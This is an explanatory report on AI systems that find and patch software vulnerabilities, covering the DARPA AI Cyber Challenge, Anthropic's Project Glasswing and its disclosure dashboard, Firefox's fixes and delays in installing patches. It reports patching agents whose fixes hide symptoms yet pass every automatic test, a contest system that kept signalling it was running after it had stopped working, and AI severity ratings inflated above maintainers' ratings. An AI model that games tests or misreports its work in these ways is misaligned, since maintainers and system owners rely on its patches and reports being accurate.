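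However, the example's 50% catch rate for human reviewers is invented, and none of these studies gave people and AI the same flawed code to review. Sun and colleagues also asked only about code they knew to be vulnerable, so a reviewer that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Programmers would soon learn to ignore such a reviewer.

A model from another company may catch what the first one missed. The best of the six agents that Wu and colleagues tested wrote secure, working solutions to 25.1% of the tasks, while 44% of the tasks had such a solution from at least one agent. None of the agents did this for the remaining 56%, so adding AI reviewers would leave some shared weaknesses. These include deciding who may see which information, where even a reminder about security barely helped. A person who knows what the program is for could write down the access rules before the agent starts,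 and AI could then check the code against them.

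## What did the DARPA AI Cyber Challenge show about automatic repair?

The AI Cyber Challenge showed that automated systems can find flaws in widely used software, prove that the flaws are real and write correct patches without human help. It also showed that a patch can pass every automatic test and still be wrong, so people have to check it. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran the contest from 2023 to 2025. Together, the finalists' systems patched 43 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted. Few operators of essential services have adopted the technology since.

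### How the contest worked

DARPA aimed the contest at open-source software, which anyone can read, use and change. DARPA (2024) said that this software underlies everything from financial systems to public utilities and health care, and that defenders lacked tools to secure it quickly and on a large scale. ARPA-H, DARPA's counterpart for health research, was a partner. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper on its entry, puts the prize money at $29.5 million.

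Each team built a cyber reasoning system, which finds vulnerabilities, proves they are real and writes patches, all without human help. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, a similar DARPA contest that ended in 2016, systems attacked and defended programs written specially for the contest. The new contest used real projects in C and Java, and its systems could use language models, which were not available to the earlier entrants.

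Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. They studied the code of all seven finalists and the organisers' records. Many of the researchers belonged to the winning team and others helped run the contest, but they report the mistakes of both the team and the organisers.

Forty-two teams entered, and seven reached the 2025 final, where their systems ran unattended for about 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. The 48 scored tasks came from 24 projects, including curl, which transfers data over the internet, and systemd, which starts and manages services on many Linux computers. In 16 tasks the system had to search a whole project for flaws, and in the other 32 it was given a recent code change and looked for flaws the change had introduced or exposed.

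The organisers planted 63 flaws, 40 in C and 23 in Java. They wrote most of these flaws for the contest, modelling them on past vulnerabilities, so that the language models could not simply recall a published fix.

A correct patch earned up to six points, and proof that a flaw was real earned up to two. A system could gain another point for judging whether a warning from another tool was genuine, and up to seven for correctly grouping the findings about one flaw. Late submissions earned as little as half the points of immediate ones. A team whose submissions on a task were right only half the time lost only about 6% of its points for that task, but a volunteer maintainer would probably stop reading a contributor's patches if half of them were wrong.

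### From source code to tested patch

A cyber reasoning system first chooses where to look for flaws. It runs tools that search the source code for risky patterns, such as copying data without checking its length, and many systems also use a language model to choose which results to pursue. If the task concerns a recent change, the system can start with the changed lines, but the flaw may be elsewhere. *PatchIsland* (2026) gives the example of a change that activates a feature whose code was already faulty.

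The system then tries to make the program fail, mainly by fuzzing, which means running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. A fuzzer often starts with valid files and alters them at random. When an altered file makes the program run code that no earlier file reached, the fuzzer keeps that file and alters it further. Extra checks added to the program stop it as soon as it does something forbidden, such as reading past the end of a list. The fuzzer needs a harness, a small piece of code that feeds each input to the part of the program under test.

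Random changes to an input rarely get past some kinds of check. Suppose a program runs the faulty code only if the input contains one particular eight-byte value. A fuzzer that tried 10,000 random values a second would take about 58 million years on average to hit it. Fuzzers have ways round simple checks like this, but these often fail when the program decompresses or decodes the input first. A language model can read the source code, work out what form the input must take and write a short script that produces a suitable one. The fuzzer can then start from that input, even if it doesn't trigger the flaw.

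A proof of vulnerability is an input that triggers the flaw, usually by crashing the program. It rules out most false alarms and lets a maintainer confirm the problem by running the program on that input, without trusting the system's explanation.

A language model receives the crash report, searches the code for the cause and writes a patch. The system rebuilds the program with the patch, runs the crashing input again and usually runs the project's own tests to check whether anything else broke. If a test fails, most systems have the model study the failure and try again. Before submitting a patch, most teams tried it against further crashing inputs, and two also ran the fuzzer briefly on some patched programs.

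### What the systems found and fixed

DARPA published two sets of percentages for the final. Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the slides from the prize ceremony, reports that the finalists found 54 of 70 planted flaws and patched 43. The organisers later determined that there were only 63 planted flaws, and DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) now gives the corrected percentages.

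| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, as first announced | Final, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 70 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (77%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (61%) | 43 (68%) |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes | 45 minutes |

The teams patched 68% of all 63 flaws and 80% of the flaws they found. DARPA's corrected page wrongly describes the 68% as a share of the flaws found. These totals combine all seven systems, so an organisation running only one should expect lower rates.

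The improvement since the semifinal is large, but better systems may account for only part of it. The final used different projects and newer language models. The organisers had also dropped a rule that a team had to prove a flaw existed before it could earn points for patching it. That rule had held back teams that were good at repair but weak at discovery.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA initially counted 18 of these, six in C and 12 in Java, and 11 patches, all for Java. The lack of C patches is weak evidence that C is harder to repair, because there were only six unplanted C flaws and the teams patched most of the planted ones. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 unplanted flaws, 12 of them patched. Many of the Java flaws made the program run out of memory or stack space, which can crash a service but doesn't usually let an attacker take control of it.

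Generating a patch in 45 minutes can shorten the time between finding a flaw and offering a fix, but it doesn't shorten the time owners take to install it.

DARPA's figure of about $152 per successful task is much lower than the cost of a correct patch. Carney counted each proof, patch, assessed warning and group of findings as a separate success, so one flaw could count several times for each team that found it. The teams spent $359,000 in total and, going by the submission records that Zhang and colleagues published, produced 99 correct patches, often for the same flaws. Each correct patch therefore cost about $3,600, including the cost of finding the flaw. This is still affordable for software that millions of people use, though perhaps not for a volunteer with no budget.

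### Three designs, and why the scores don't rank them

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won the $4 million first prize. Its system, Atlantis, combined several independent ways of finding flaws with eight patching agents that worked differently, so one might succeed where another failed. The team concluded that AI alone was not enough and put much of its effort into improving fuzzers and other traditional tools.

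The New York company Trail of Bits came second with Buttercup. Its engineers divided the job into fixed steps and used language models only where ordinary tools were not enough. They avoided the most expensive models because they believed cheaper ones could do well-defined steps. Theori, with researchers in the United States and South Korea, came third with RoboDuck. This system gave language models the most freedom, and it sometimes submitted patches for flaws it had not proved were real.

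| Team | Score | Spending | Correct patches | Spending per correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | $103,300 | 31 of 37 | $3,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | $39,600 | 19 of 24 | $2,100 |
| Theori | 210.7 | $31,800 | 20 of 63 | $1,600 |

Theori's system produced the most correct patches per dollar, but a user would have had to pick out the 20 good patches from 63. Theori lost 16.3 points for wrong submissions and finished 8.7 points short of second place. Before the results, Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) had identified how aggressively to submit findings as one of the teams' main disagreements.

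Reliability had an even larger effect. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on, then almost stopped scoring about halfway through. Zhang and colleagues suspect that both teams' systems ran out of disk space on Wireshark, a network-analysis program that took up about a terabyte once compiled. The last-placed system, Lacrosse, ran out of memory on its main scheduling computer and never recovered. Another team lost most of its patch points because of a fault in the code that submitted its patches.

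Even Atlantis failed on every task from one Java project, where it did nothing except signal that it was still running. A company that relied on such a system to protect its software could believe the system was searching and finding no flaws after it had stopped searching.

Atlantis beat Trail of Bits by nearly 80% partly because it kept working throughout the week, so the gap doesn't show how much better its techniques were. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system using only basic techniques would have finished in the top three if it had applied them reliably.

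### What language models added

To see how much the language models contributed, Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing, without a language model, on the planted flaws. It found 34 of the 63, including 30 of the 40 in C but only four of the 23 in Java. Java programs often require highly structured input, such as a correctly formatted spreadsheet, which random changes tend to make invalid.

The contest systems found 22 flaws that this fuzzing missed. In 15 of those cases, the task specified which code had recently changed. Language models therefore seem especially useful when something narrows the search, as when developers check each change before accepting it. The results are weaker evidence that the same systems could find overlooked flaws in millions of lines of old code.

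Both approaches failed on some flaws. To reach two of the flaws in curl, for example, a system had to get several steps of encryption or encoding exactly right, and the models' small errors added up.

Language models can also recognise a repeated mistake. One function in a networking program contained five similar flaws. Three systems patched some flaws they had not proved, because they recognised the pattern and corrected every instance. A fuzzer would have had to trigger each flaw separately.

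### Patches that pass the tests but are wrong

A patch can stop a particular crash without removing the flaw behind it. To measure how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues tested two simpler patching agents, MultiRetrieval (one of the eight patching agents in Atlantis) and the general-purpose agent Claude Code. They gave both agents the crashing input for each planted flaw. Two experts then reviewed the patches that passed every automatic test.

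| Agent | Passed automatic tests | Wrong on expert review | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRetrieval | 57 | 26 (46%) | 31 |
| Claude Code | 53 | 20 (38%) | 33 |

If the researchers had relied on the tests, they would have credited MultiRetrieval with 1.8 times as many fixes as it really made.

Some patches hid the symptom without fixing the cause. When a program got stuck in an endless loop, an agent would often just limit the number of repetitions. Other patches blocked one route to the flaw but left a second one open. A few changed what the program did. One made an image library produce the wrong colours at the edges of pictures, which no test covered. Another removed a line that released memory, so the program would use more and more of it.

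About half of the 202 counted patches across all seven teams were correct, but the better systems made fewer mistakes. Team Atlanta got about 16% of its submitted patches wrong, and Trail of Bits got 21% wrong. All 11 patches from the academic team Shellphish were correct, perhaps because it filtered its patches strictly and fuzzed each patched program for five minutes. More than two-thirds of the patches from Theori and the fourth-placed team were wrong, mostly because of bursts of bad submissions on one or two tasks.

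These rates can't be compared directly with those of MultiRetrieval and Claude Code, which attempted all 63 flaws, while the contest systems mostly submitted patches for flaws they had already managed to trigger. But even the lower rates are too high for a maintainer to accept patches without reading them. A bad patch can stop equipment from working. An incomplete one may be worse, because it shows attackers where to look and leaves them a way in while the owner believes the problem is solved.

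Running Claude Code on all the flaws cost only about $120 in model fees, but reviewing the results took a person-week of expert time. Cheap patches therefore won't help a project much if it has nobody qualified to review them.

### What planted flaws fail to test

The organisers planted 63 flaws, so they could tell that the finalists had missed nine. The share missed can't be measured in ordinary software, where nobody knows how many flaws remain and a system that finds ten could have found nearly all of them or hardly any.

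But the planted flaws were easier to handle than many real ones. A single basic technique could find or fix about half of them. Many had textbook solutions, such as checking the length of data before copying it. In a few cases the organisers had inserted an obvious backdoor, labelled with the word "flag", and the correct patch just deleted it.

The projects were also unusually well prepared. They used the format of OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source software, which includes instructions for building each program and harnesses for fuzzing it. The organisers did not score the five tasks that had no harness. Much of the world's software has neither such instructions nor harnesses, so someone would have to write them first.

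The contest also depended on flaws that trigger a crash or another alarm. It included some that let an attacker read forbidden files or run commands, because special checks can detect those. But if a clinic's website shows one patient's records to another, nothing crashes, and no general-purpose check can tell that the second patient shouldn't see them. Wu and colleagues found that coding agents are also bad at preventing this kind of flaw, so automated repair may miss the same flaws that automated coding leaves in.

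The contest did not test whether maintainers would accept the systems' patches or whether owners would install them. It also did not test ways to prevent whole classes of flaw, which DARPA's TRACTOR programme aims to do by translating C code into Rust.

### Finding real flaws after the prize

DARPA and ARPA-H set aside another $1.4 million for finalists. The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025) reported that, to receive the money, teams would have to show that they had deployed their technology in critical infrastructure projects. In practice, most of the work seems to have gone into the open-source software that infrastructure depends on.

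By March 2026 the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database program SQLite, according to Cybersecurity Dive. DARPA paid out $830,000. One team found flaws in the Linux kernel that could have let attackers cripple devices widely used in critical infrastructure. Finding these vulnerabilities is better evidence of practical value than finding the planted ones, but it doesn't show what share of the flaws in those projects the systems missed.

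Infrastructure operators have been slow to adopt the systems. Tyler Nighswander, a researcher at Theori, told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had signed agreements with "fewer than five" of them. Some operators didn't understand how the technology would work with their equipment, some thought their own staff were enough, and some were interested but couldn't get permission. These are mostly organisational problems, which a better language model won't solve.

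The most successful deployment so far is in health care. Trail of Bits has worked with the US Department of Health and Human Services to look for flaws in medical devices, and says the project has fixed many. The company had to build a new system for this, because Buttercup was designed to read source code and device software usually comes as machine code. Software for industrial controllers often does too.

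Operators who never sign an agreement can still benefit, because their suppliers use many of the same open-source packages. When a team fixes a flaw in one of these packages, the fix can reach pumps and hospital monitors, but only after the supplier adopts the new version and the customer installs it.

All seven finalists published their code, but Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, found the systems "largely unusable" outside the original teams more than six months later. The systems had been designed for the contest's cloud set-up, which no longer existed, and Atlantis needed more than 20 rented machines. This verdict seems a little harsh, since the same paper lists versions of three systems that can run on one computer, and the researchers were promoting their own solution, a common framework also called OSS-CRS. They used it to run Atlantis without the contest's cloud set-up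 and found ten new bugs, three of them serious, in eight projects.

OpenSSF, the Linux Foundation's open-source security group, now hosts the framework together with the fourth-placed team's system. This matters because teams often abandon research software when the funding ends. A small project still needs money for computing and language models, and someone to read the results.

### Do general-purpose models make these systems unnecessary?

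General-purpose models now do part of the work. Claude Code was not designed for the contest, but even with a model from early 2025 it did slightly better than the purpose-built MultiRetrieval. Much stronger models have appeared since, including Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. Zhang and colleagues call the bug-finding and repair results of early 2026 "striking" and expect future systems to need less elaborate designs.

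Specialised design still seems to help with difficult repairs. *Prism* (2026) describes a set of cooperating agents that fixed 77 of 92 vulnerabilities from the contest, between 27 and 70 percentage points more than the alternatives. The agents fixed 13 of 21 flaws where the crash report didn't point to the code that needed changing. Prism runs on language models, so its advantage comes from how it organises the work, and a future model might make these repairs without that structure.

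Tests on the contest's flaws may also overstate newer models' ability. The organisers wrote new flaws so that models couldn't have seen the answers, but this protection weakens as the material becomes public and enters training data. Memorisation is already a problem elsewhere. In *PatchBench*, a September 2026 study summarised by Vaughan (2026), about one in four fixes by AI agents reproduced a patch that the model had memorised. Checking only that the crash had stopped overstated success by a factor of 1.83 on average, almost the same as for MultiRetrieval. At that factor, a reported success rate of 80% would mean a real one of about 44%.

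Even with a stronger model, a repair system still has to prove a flaw by triggering it, rebuild the program and run the tests. These steps catch the model's mistakes, and they work the same way whichever model proposed the patch. The contest's most lasting contribution may be this checking system, which users can keep when they replace the language model.

The finalists argue that their systems are much cheaper too. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits told Cybersecurity Dive that companies might spend $50,000 to $75,000 searching a large program with Claude and end up with unimportant bugs. Brunson has an interest in the comparison, and nobody seems to have run both kinds of tool on the same software with the same budget.

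The open-source systems still depend on the large AI companies. About 94% of the finalists' spending on language models went to Anthropic and OpenAI, so a suspension like the one that removed Fable 5 in June 2026 could halt repair work at many organisations at once. According to Chin and colleagues, five of the seven systems reached their models through LiteLLM, the program that attackers poisoned in March 2026. OSS-CRS also uses it. An organisation that installs a repair system has to protect it like any other agent with credentials, because an attacker who controlled it could see unfixed flaws and tamper with the patches.

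## Are the flaws that AI finds being fixed?

Companies that use AI to search their own code often fix what it finds within weeks. Open-source software, much of it maintained by volunteers, is usually fixed more slowly. By 2 November 2026 its maintainers had released patches for about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Each patch then has to reach every machine that runs the software, which tends to take longest in hospitals, water companies and other essential services.

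### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 so that defenders could use its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, before attackers had anything similar. The launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026), lists 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations also received access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use of the model.

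By then the model had found some very old flaws. One in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Tests can run a faulty line repeatedly without revealing the fault if none of their inputs triggers it.

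Glasswing's partners mostly search their own software, while Anthropic searches open-source projects and reports flaws to the maintainers. In a May update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical. Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. The update gives no total for the flaws the partners had fixed.

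Few of Project Glasswing's first partners ran essential services. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 organisations in June and acknowledged that power, water and health care had not been well represented. Anthropic also said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the patches installed. In October it moved Glasswing's members into a larger programme that security teams can apply to join.

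OpenAI has a similar effort. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled "Vulnerability Patch Wave"* reports that software vendors were using OpenAI's models to find flaws while the public still had no access to them. Google DeepMind put more emphasis on repair. In October 2025 it announced CodeMender, an agent that both finds flaws and writes patches, and said the agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months. DeepMind's researchers checked every patch before sending it. This section focuses mostly on Anthropic's project because Anthropic has published running totals for each step between finding a flaw and patching it.

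### Firefox

Repair can be fast when one organisation both finds the flaws and fixes them, as Mozilla does with its Firefox browser. Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had identified. Firefox 148, which Mozilla had checked with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, fixed 22, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, called 271 "an extraordinary number".

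Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes how engineers ran many copies of an agent at once, each on its own temporary machine and assigned to one file of Firefox's code. They told each agent that its file contained a bug and asked it to find the bug and build a test that triggered it. The test filtered out most wrong guesses, a problem that had made Mozilla's earlier experiments with GPT-4 impractical. Staff then removed duplicates, ranked the remaining bugs by severity and passed them to the engineers responsible for the affected parts of the browser.

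Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high-severity bug on its own usually isn't enough to take over a computer, because Firefox runs each website in a restricted process and an attacker needs a second flaw to escape it. Some of the 271 bugs could let an attacker escape, and bugs of this kind are especially hard to find by fuzzing.

Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. More than 100 people contributed code, and few open-source projects have that many people available. Mozilla also controls the release of its own browser, and Firefox normally updates itself, so most users didn't have to do anything to get the fixes.

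Other companies have also repaired their own code quickly. Anthropic sells Claude Security, a tool that searches a customer's code and suggests fixes. In its first three weeks, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes much of that speed to the customers owning the code, since they didn't have to report the flaw to a volunteer and wait for a fix.

### What happened to 37,966 possible flaws

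Anthropic publishes a dashboard of the flaws its models find in open-source software. On 2 November, Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 candidates, meaning crashes or suspected vulnerabilities before anyone has checked them. Six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 (94%) as real.

Anthropic had reported 1,862 of the reviewed findings to maintainers. It had sent another 3,225 without the outside review, sometimes at the maintainers' request. Of these 5,087 reports, maintainers had responded to 3,635 and released patches for 629.

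The dashboard began on 22 May, and Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the totals a day later.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reports patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

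The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, while the number without a known patch tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported an average of about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the 4,458 outstanding flaws, even if Anthropic reported no more.

These totals are hard to interpret, partly because some of the 3,225 unchecked reports are probably false alarms, which need no patch. But if the unchecked reports were as accurate as the reviewed findings, removing the false alarms would raise the patched share only from 12% to 13%. Even if all 629 patches had gone to reviewed findings, maintainers would have fixed only about a third of those findings.

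Maintainers also fix some flaws without telling anyone. Anthropic searches for these silent fixes but probably misses some, so 629 is likely an undercount.

Many of the reports are recent. Under coordinated disclosure, maintainers usually get 90 days before the finder publishes the details, and anything reported after early August was still within that period on 2 November. The reports sent by 22 May were not. Even if all 629 patches had been for those 1,596 reports, about 60% of them would still have had no known patch more than five months later. (Anthropic has since withdrawn some reports, so the true minimum is somewhat lower.)

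The two columns also count slightly different things. The May figures covered Mythos Preview, while the November figures include other Claude models. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) adds that the total number of reports fell between October and November because the company stopped counting many that it found were duplicates of its other findings. Removing duplicates raises the patched share even if no more flaws are fixed.

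Maintainers seem to fix the most dangerous flaws first. By May they had patched 75 of the 530 reported flaws rated high or critical (14%), but only 22 of the other 1,066 (2%). The overall share of flaws patched therefore makes the remaining danger look a little worse than it is.

### How well do Anthropic's claims hold up?

Bruce Schneier had become much more sceptical by June. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026), he complained that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, that something about the data seemed "fishy", and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding the details. He also rejected the common belief that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

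His complaint about patches was fair in June and is weaker now. The share is still low, at 12%, but delays at overworked projects are enough to explain most of the shortfall. Outsiders can also check more than they could in June. The dashboard names dozens of patched flaws in well-known software and publishes a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, for the rest. When Anthropic releases the details of a flaw, anyone can use the hash to confirm that the company hasn't altered them. A hash can't show that the flaw is real, though, so people still have to take Anthropic's word for most of the total.

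Schneier's claim about other models is harder to settle. The jump from 22 bugs to 271 in Firefox seems to support Anthropic, but Mozilla also greatly improved its own search system in the meantime and credits both changes. Australia's cyber agency says cheap open-weight models can reproduce many of Mythos's discoveries, according to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*. But reproducing a discovery may be much easier than making it if the researchers already know which part of the program to search.

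The security company VulnCheck, which has examined the figures most closely, first counted them in April. It found 40 CVE entries that credited Anthropic's researchers or collaborators, but could tie only one explicitly to Glasswing. In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to report all its candidates at its pace until then. By November, the number of candidates had grown faster than the number of reports. Anthropic had nearly 33,000 left to report, which would take more than four years at its average rate since May. Many of these will turn out to be duplicates or harmless, but someone still has to check them.

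When Glasswing was almost five months old, Garrity (2026) returned to the subject in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. He found only 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's detailed ledger, though Anthropic claimed 421 on its dashboard. Timing may explain part of the gap, because Anthropic generally waits 45 days after a patch before publishing full details. Garrity also doubted Anthropic's accuracy rate, since the ledger had more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. That comparison is weak evidence, because Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when it edits the details and issues a new hash. Still, the duplicates Anthropic removed in November suggest Garrity was right to distrust the totals.

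His strongest evidence concerns severity. Among flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Anthropic's own May figures show a similar pattern. Of 1,752 findings that Mythos had rated high or critical, reviewers confirmed that 91% were real but only 62% were that serious. A maintainer who trusted Claude's ratings would spend a lot of time on less urgent flaws.

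The accuracy rate is also less impressive than it sounds, because it includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't consider worth fixing. Garrity describes five findings that Mythos reported to the maintainers of curl, the data-transfer program. Three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a vulnerability. Five findings from a single, heavily tested program are too few to disprove a rate based on thousands, but they show why maintainers and finders may disagree about how useful the reports are.

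### Where the time goes

To check each candidate flaw, someone has to reproduce it, judge how serious it is, find out whether a fix already exists and write a report that a maintainer can use. The security firms had done this for only about 17% of the candidates by November. Anthropic says this human review is the step that limits how fast it can report flaws.

Skipping the review passes the work to maintainers, who already receive many poor reports. AI can produce a plausible but false report in seconds, and a maintainer may need hours to disprove it. Mozilla has responded by tightening its rules for paying outside researchers. It now requires a simple test that reproduces the flaw and gives low priority to reports without credible evidence.

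Some flaws are still waiting for a maintainer to fix them. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were short of time, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. Maintainers do respond to reports, and Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* gives a median response time of about five hours, citing an analysis by the security vendor Tuskira.

Anthropic has put far more money into finding flaws than into helping volunteers fix them. At launch it committed $4 million in donations, which the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* divides into $2.5 million for two open-source security groups and $1.5 million for the Apache Software Foundation. Spread over the 5,087 reports, that would be less than $800 each. In DARPA's contest, finding a flaw and patching it correctly cost about $3,600 in computing, not counting pay for reviewing the patch.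 Partners can also use their $100 million of free model access for repairs, but a model can't replace a maintainer who knows the project.

*Writing the patch.* Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average can cover only flaws already patched, so it leaves out slow cases that are still open. Many Glasswing partners now use Mythos to draft patches. These drafts help most where the maintainer has time to review them, since AI-written patches can pass every test and still be wrong.

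*Distribution.* Most people get open-source code inside an operating system, an application or a device, so they have to wait for that product's supplier to adopt the fixed version. Tuskira found that one flaw in the image software ImageMagick can affect 18 or more packages that depend on it. Commercial scanners detect a flaw only after it appears in public databases, so companies that rely on them also have to wait for that. In May, about 95% of the flaws Anthropic had reported had no public notice.

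System owners test patches before installing them because stricter checks on input may reject messages that used to work, and replacing one package may mean replacing several others. Tuskira estimates that organisations commonly take two to six weeks to test a patch for an ordinary software package, and that the whole process, from the private report of a flaw to a fix running in a company, takes three to five months. Tuskira sells security products and based the longer figure on a model of the process, so that figure is a rough guide.

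### Why essential services come last

A water company that needs a patch for its pump controllers has to wait for both the maintainer and the manufacturer, and then until it can stop the pumps.

Suppose a maintainer fixes a flaw in two weeks, the manufacturer takes six weeks to test and release the update, and the water company installs updates only during a yearly shutdown. The average wait for a shutdown would be about 26 weeks, for a total of about 34 weeks. If AI cut the two weeks of patch writing to an hour, the process would still take about 32 weeks.

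Such delays affect software in which AI is already finding flaws. Anthropic's dashboard lists published vulnerabilities in open62541, which industrial machines use to exchange data, and in DHIS2, which health ministries in many countries use to manage health records and statistics. The dashboard can record whether the maintainers released a fix, but not whether any factory or clinic installed it.

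The best data on how quickly patches are installed covers organisations in general. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days after patches became available to fix half of the flaws on a US government list of vulnerabilities that attackers were already exploiting. Organisations have the most reason to fix these flaws quickly. Hospitals, water companies and factories probably take longer, but there is little comparable data on them.

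*Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management* (Dissanayake, Zahedi and colleagues, 2022) helps explain the delays. It examined 132 delayed patching tasks in health care over four years. The most common cause was poor coordination among the people involved, and most delays happened while staff were installing the patches. A hospital's IT team may have to agree on a date with the ward that uses a machine, the department that owns it and the company that supplies its software. Better patches from an AI model won't bring about that agreement.

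Some machines will never receive a patch because their makers no longer support them, so their owners have to replace them or isolate them from the network. Even when an update is available, organisations may be slow to install it. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Are you ready for the patch wave* warns that many ransomware groups scan the internet for organisations that haven't installed available updates, and that these groups expect old systems and worries about disruption to cause delays.

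### The patch wave

Large software makers have begun to disclose many more serious flaws. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, counted CVE entries from 21 major organisations, including Microsoft, Apple, Cisco and Linux. In June 2026 the number rated high or critical was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Epoch AI thinks better tools almost certainly caused some of the rise, but greater interest in finding bugs may also have contributed. The 21 organisations mostly make general computing products, so the count shows little about industrial equipment.

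In the spring, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had told organisations to prepare for this. Computer Weekly's *UK's NCSC warns of 'wave of patches'* quotes the centre's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, who expects a "forced correction" as AI exposes weaknesses that have built up over years of putting short-term gains ahead of security. He predicts a rush of updates, many of them critical, across open-source and commercial software.

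Suppose a hospital's IT team can test and install 50 patches for serious flaws a month and normally receives 40. If the number it receives rises 3.5-fold to 140 and its capacity stays the same, the team falls behind by 90 patches a month and has 540 left to install after six months.

The increase in work should be smaller than the increase in the CVE count, because one update can fix many flaws. Installing Firefox 150, for example, fixed all 271 bugs that Mythos found. The CVE count can also understate the number of flaws, since Mozilla grouped 316 bugs from that release under three CVE entries. Neither the CVE count nor the number of flaws measures how much work each update creates for the people who install it.

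Owners don't have to treat every patch as urgent. Tuskira gives the example of a company that runs 1,200 copies of the web server nginx when a critical flaw in nginx is announced. Most copies don't use the affected feature or can't be reached from the internet, and only three need emergency action. But to identify those three, the company needs an accurate list of its software and how each copy is set up, which many organisations don't have.

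The National Cyber Security Centre similarly advises organisations to patch systems that face the internet first, then work inwards, and to turn on automatic updates where these don't interrupt a service. Automatic updates would remove much of the installation delay, but they are how CrowdStrike's faulty file reached so many machines so quickly. A hospital that updates its office computers automatically, but tests updates for its patient monitors before installing them, would avoid some of the delay and some of the risk from faulty updates.

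### Does finding a flaw help if nobody fixes it?

Finding a flaw doesn't weaken the software, but it creates a record that someone could steal. Whether searching for flaws makes people safer depends on how many get fixed, how many of them attackers would have found anyway, and how likely the record is to leak.

Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and attackers would find 10% of them, or 100, in the coming year. If defenders first find all 1,000 and fix 12%, 880 remain and attackers would find 88 of them, 12 fewer than without the defenders' search. But if attackers stole the defenders' list, they would have all 880, which is 792 more than they would have found themselves. On these numbers, the search does more good than harm only if the chance of a theft is below about 1.5%.

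| Share attackers would find anyway | Share defenders fix | Chance of theft at which the search stops helping |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 50% | 11% |
| 50% | 12% | 14% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% |

This simple model treats all flaws as equally harmful and assumes that owners install each fix immediately. Real defenders also keep their findings in many places, so one theft wouldn't expose everything. But the risk is real, as the WannaCry worm showed in 2017. It used an attack method leaked from the US National Security Agency, which had kept the underlying flaw secret for its own use.

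Some evidence suggests that attackers would find many of the same flaws, which strengthens the case for searching. Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that the maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, so someone else had probably found at least some of them. Mozilla has had so many duplicate reports that it now gives its own automated tools seven days to find a new bug before it will pay an outsider for reporting it. If well-meaning researchers keep finding the same flaws, criminals with similar models probably will too, though much depends on how soon they get such models.

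Once a patch is out, attackers can study it, so the danger shifts to owners who are slow to install it. A Firefox user whose browser updates overnight is almost certainly safer because of Mythos. A hospital that can update its scanner only once a year may be in more danger for months, because a flaw that perhaps nobody knew about is now public.

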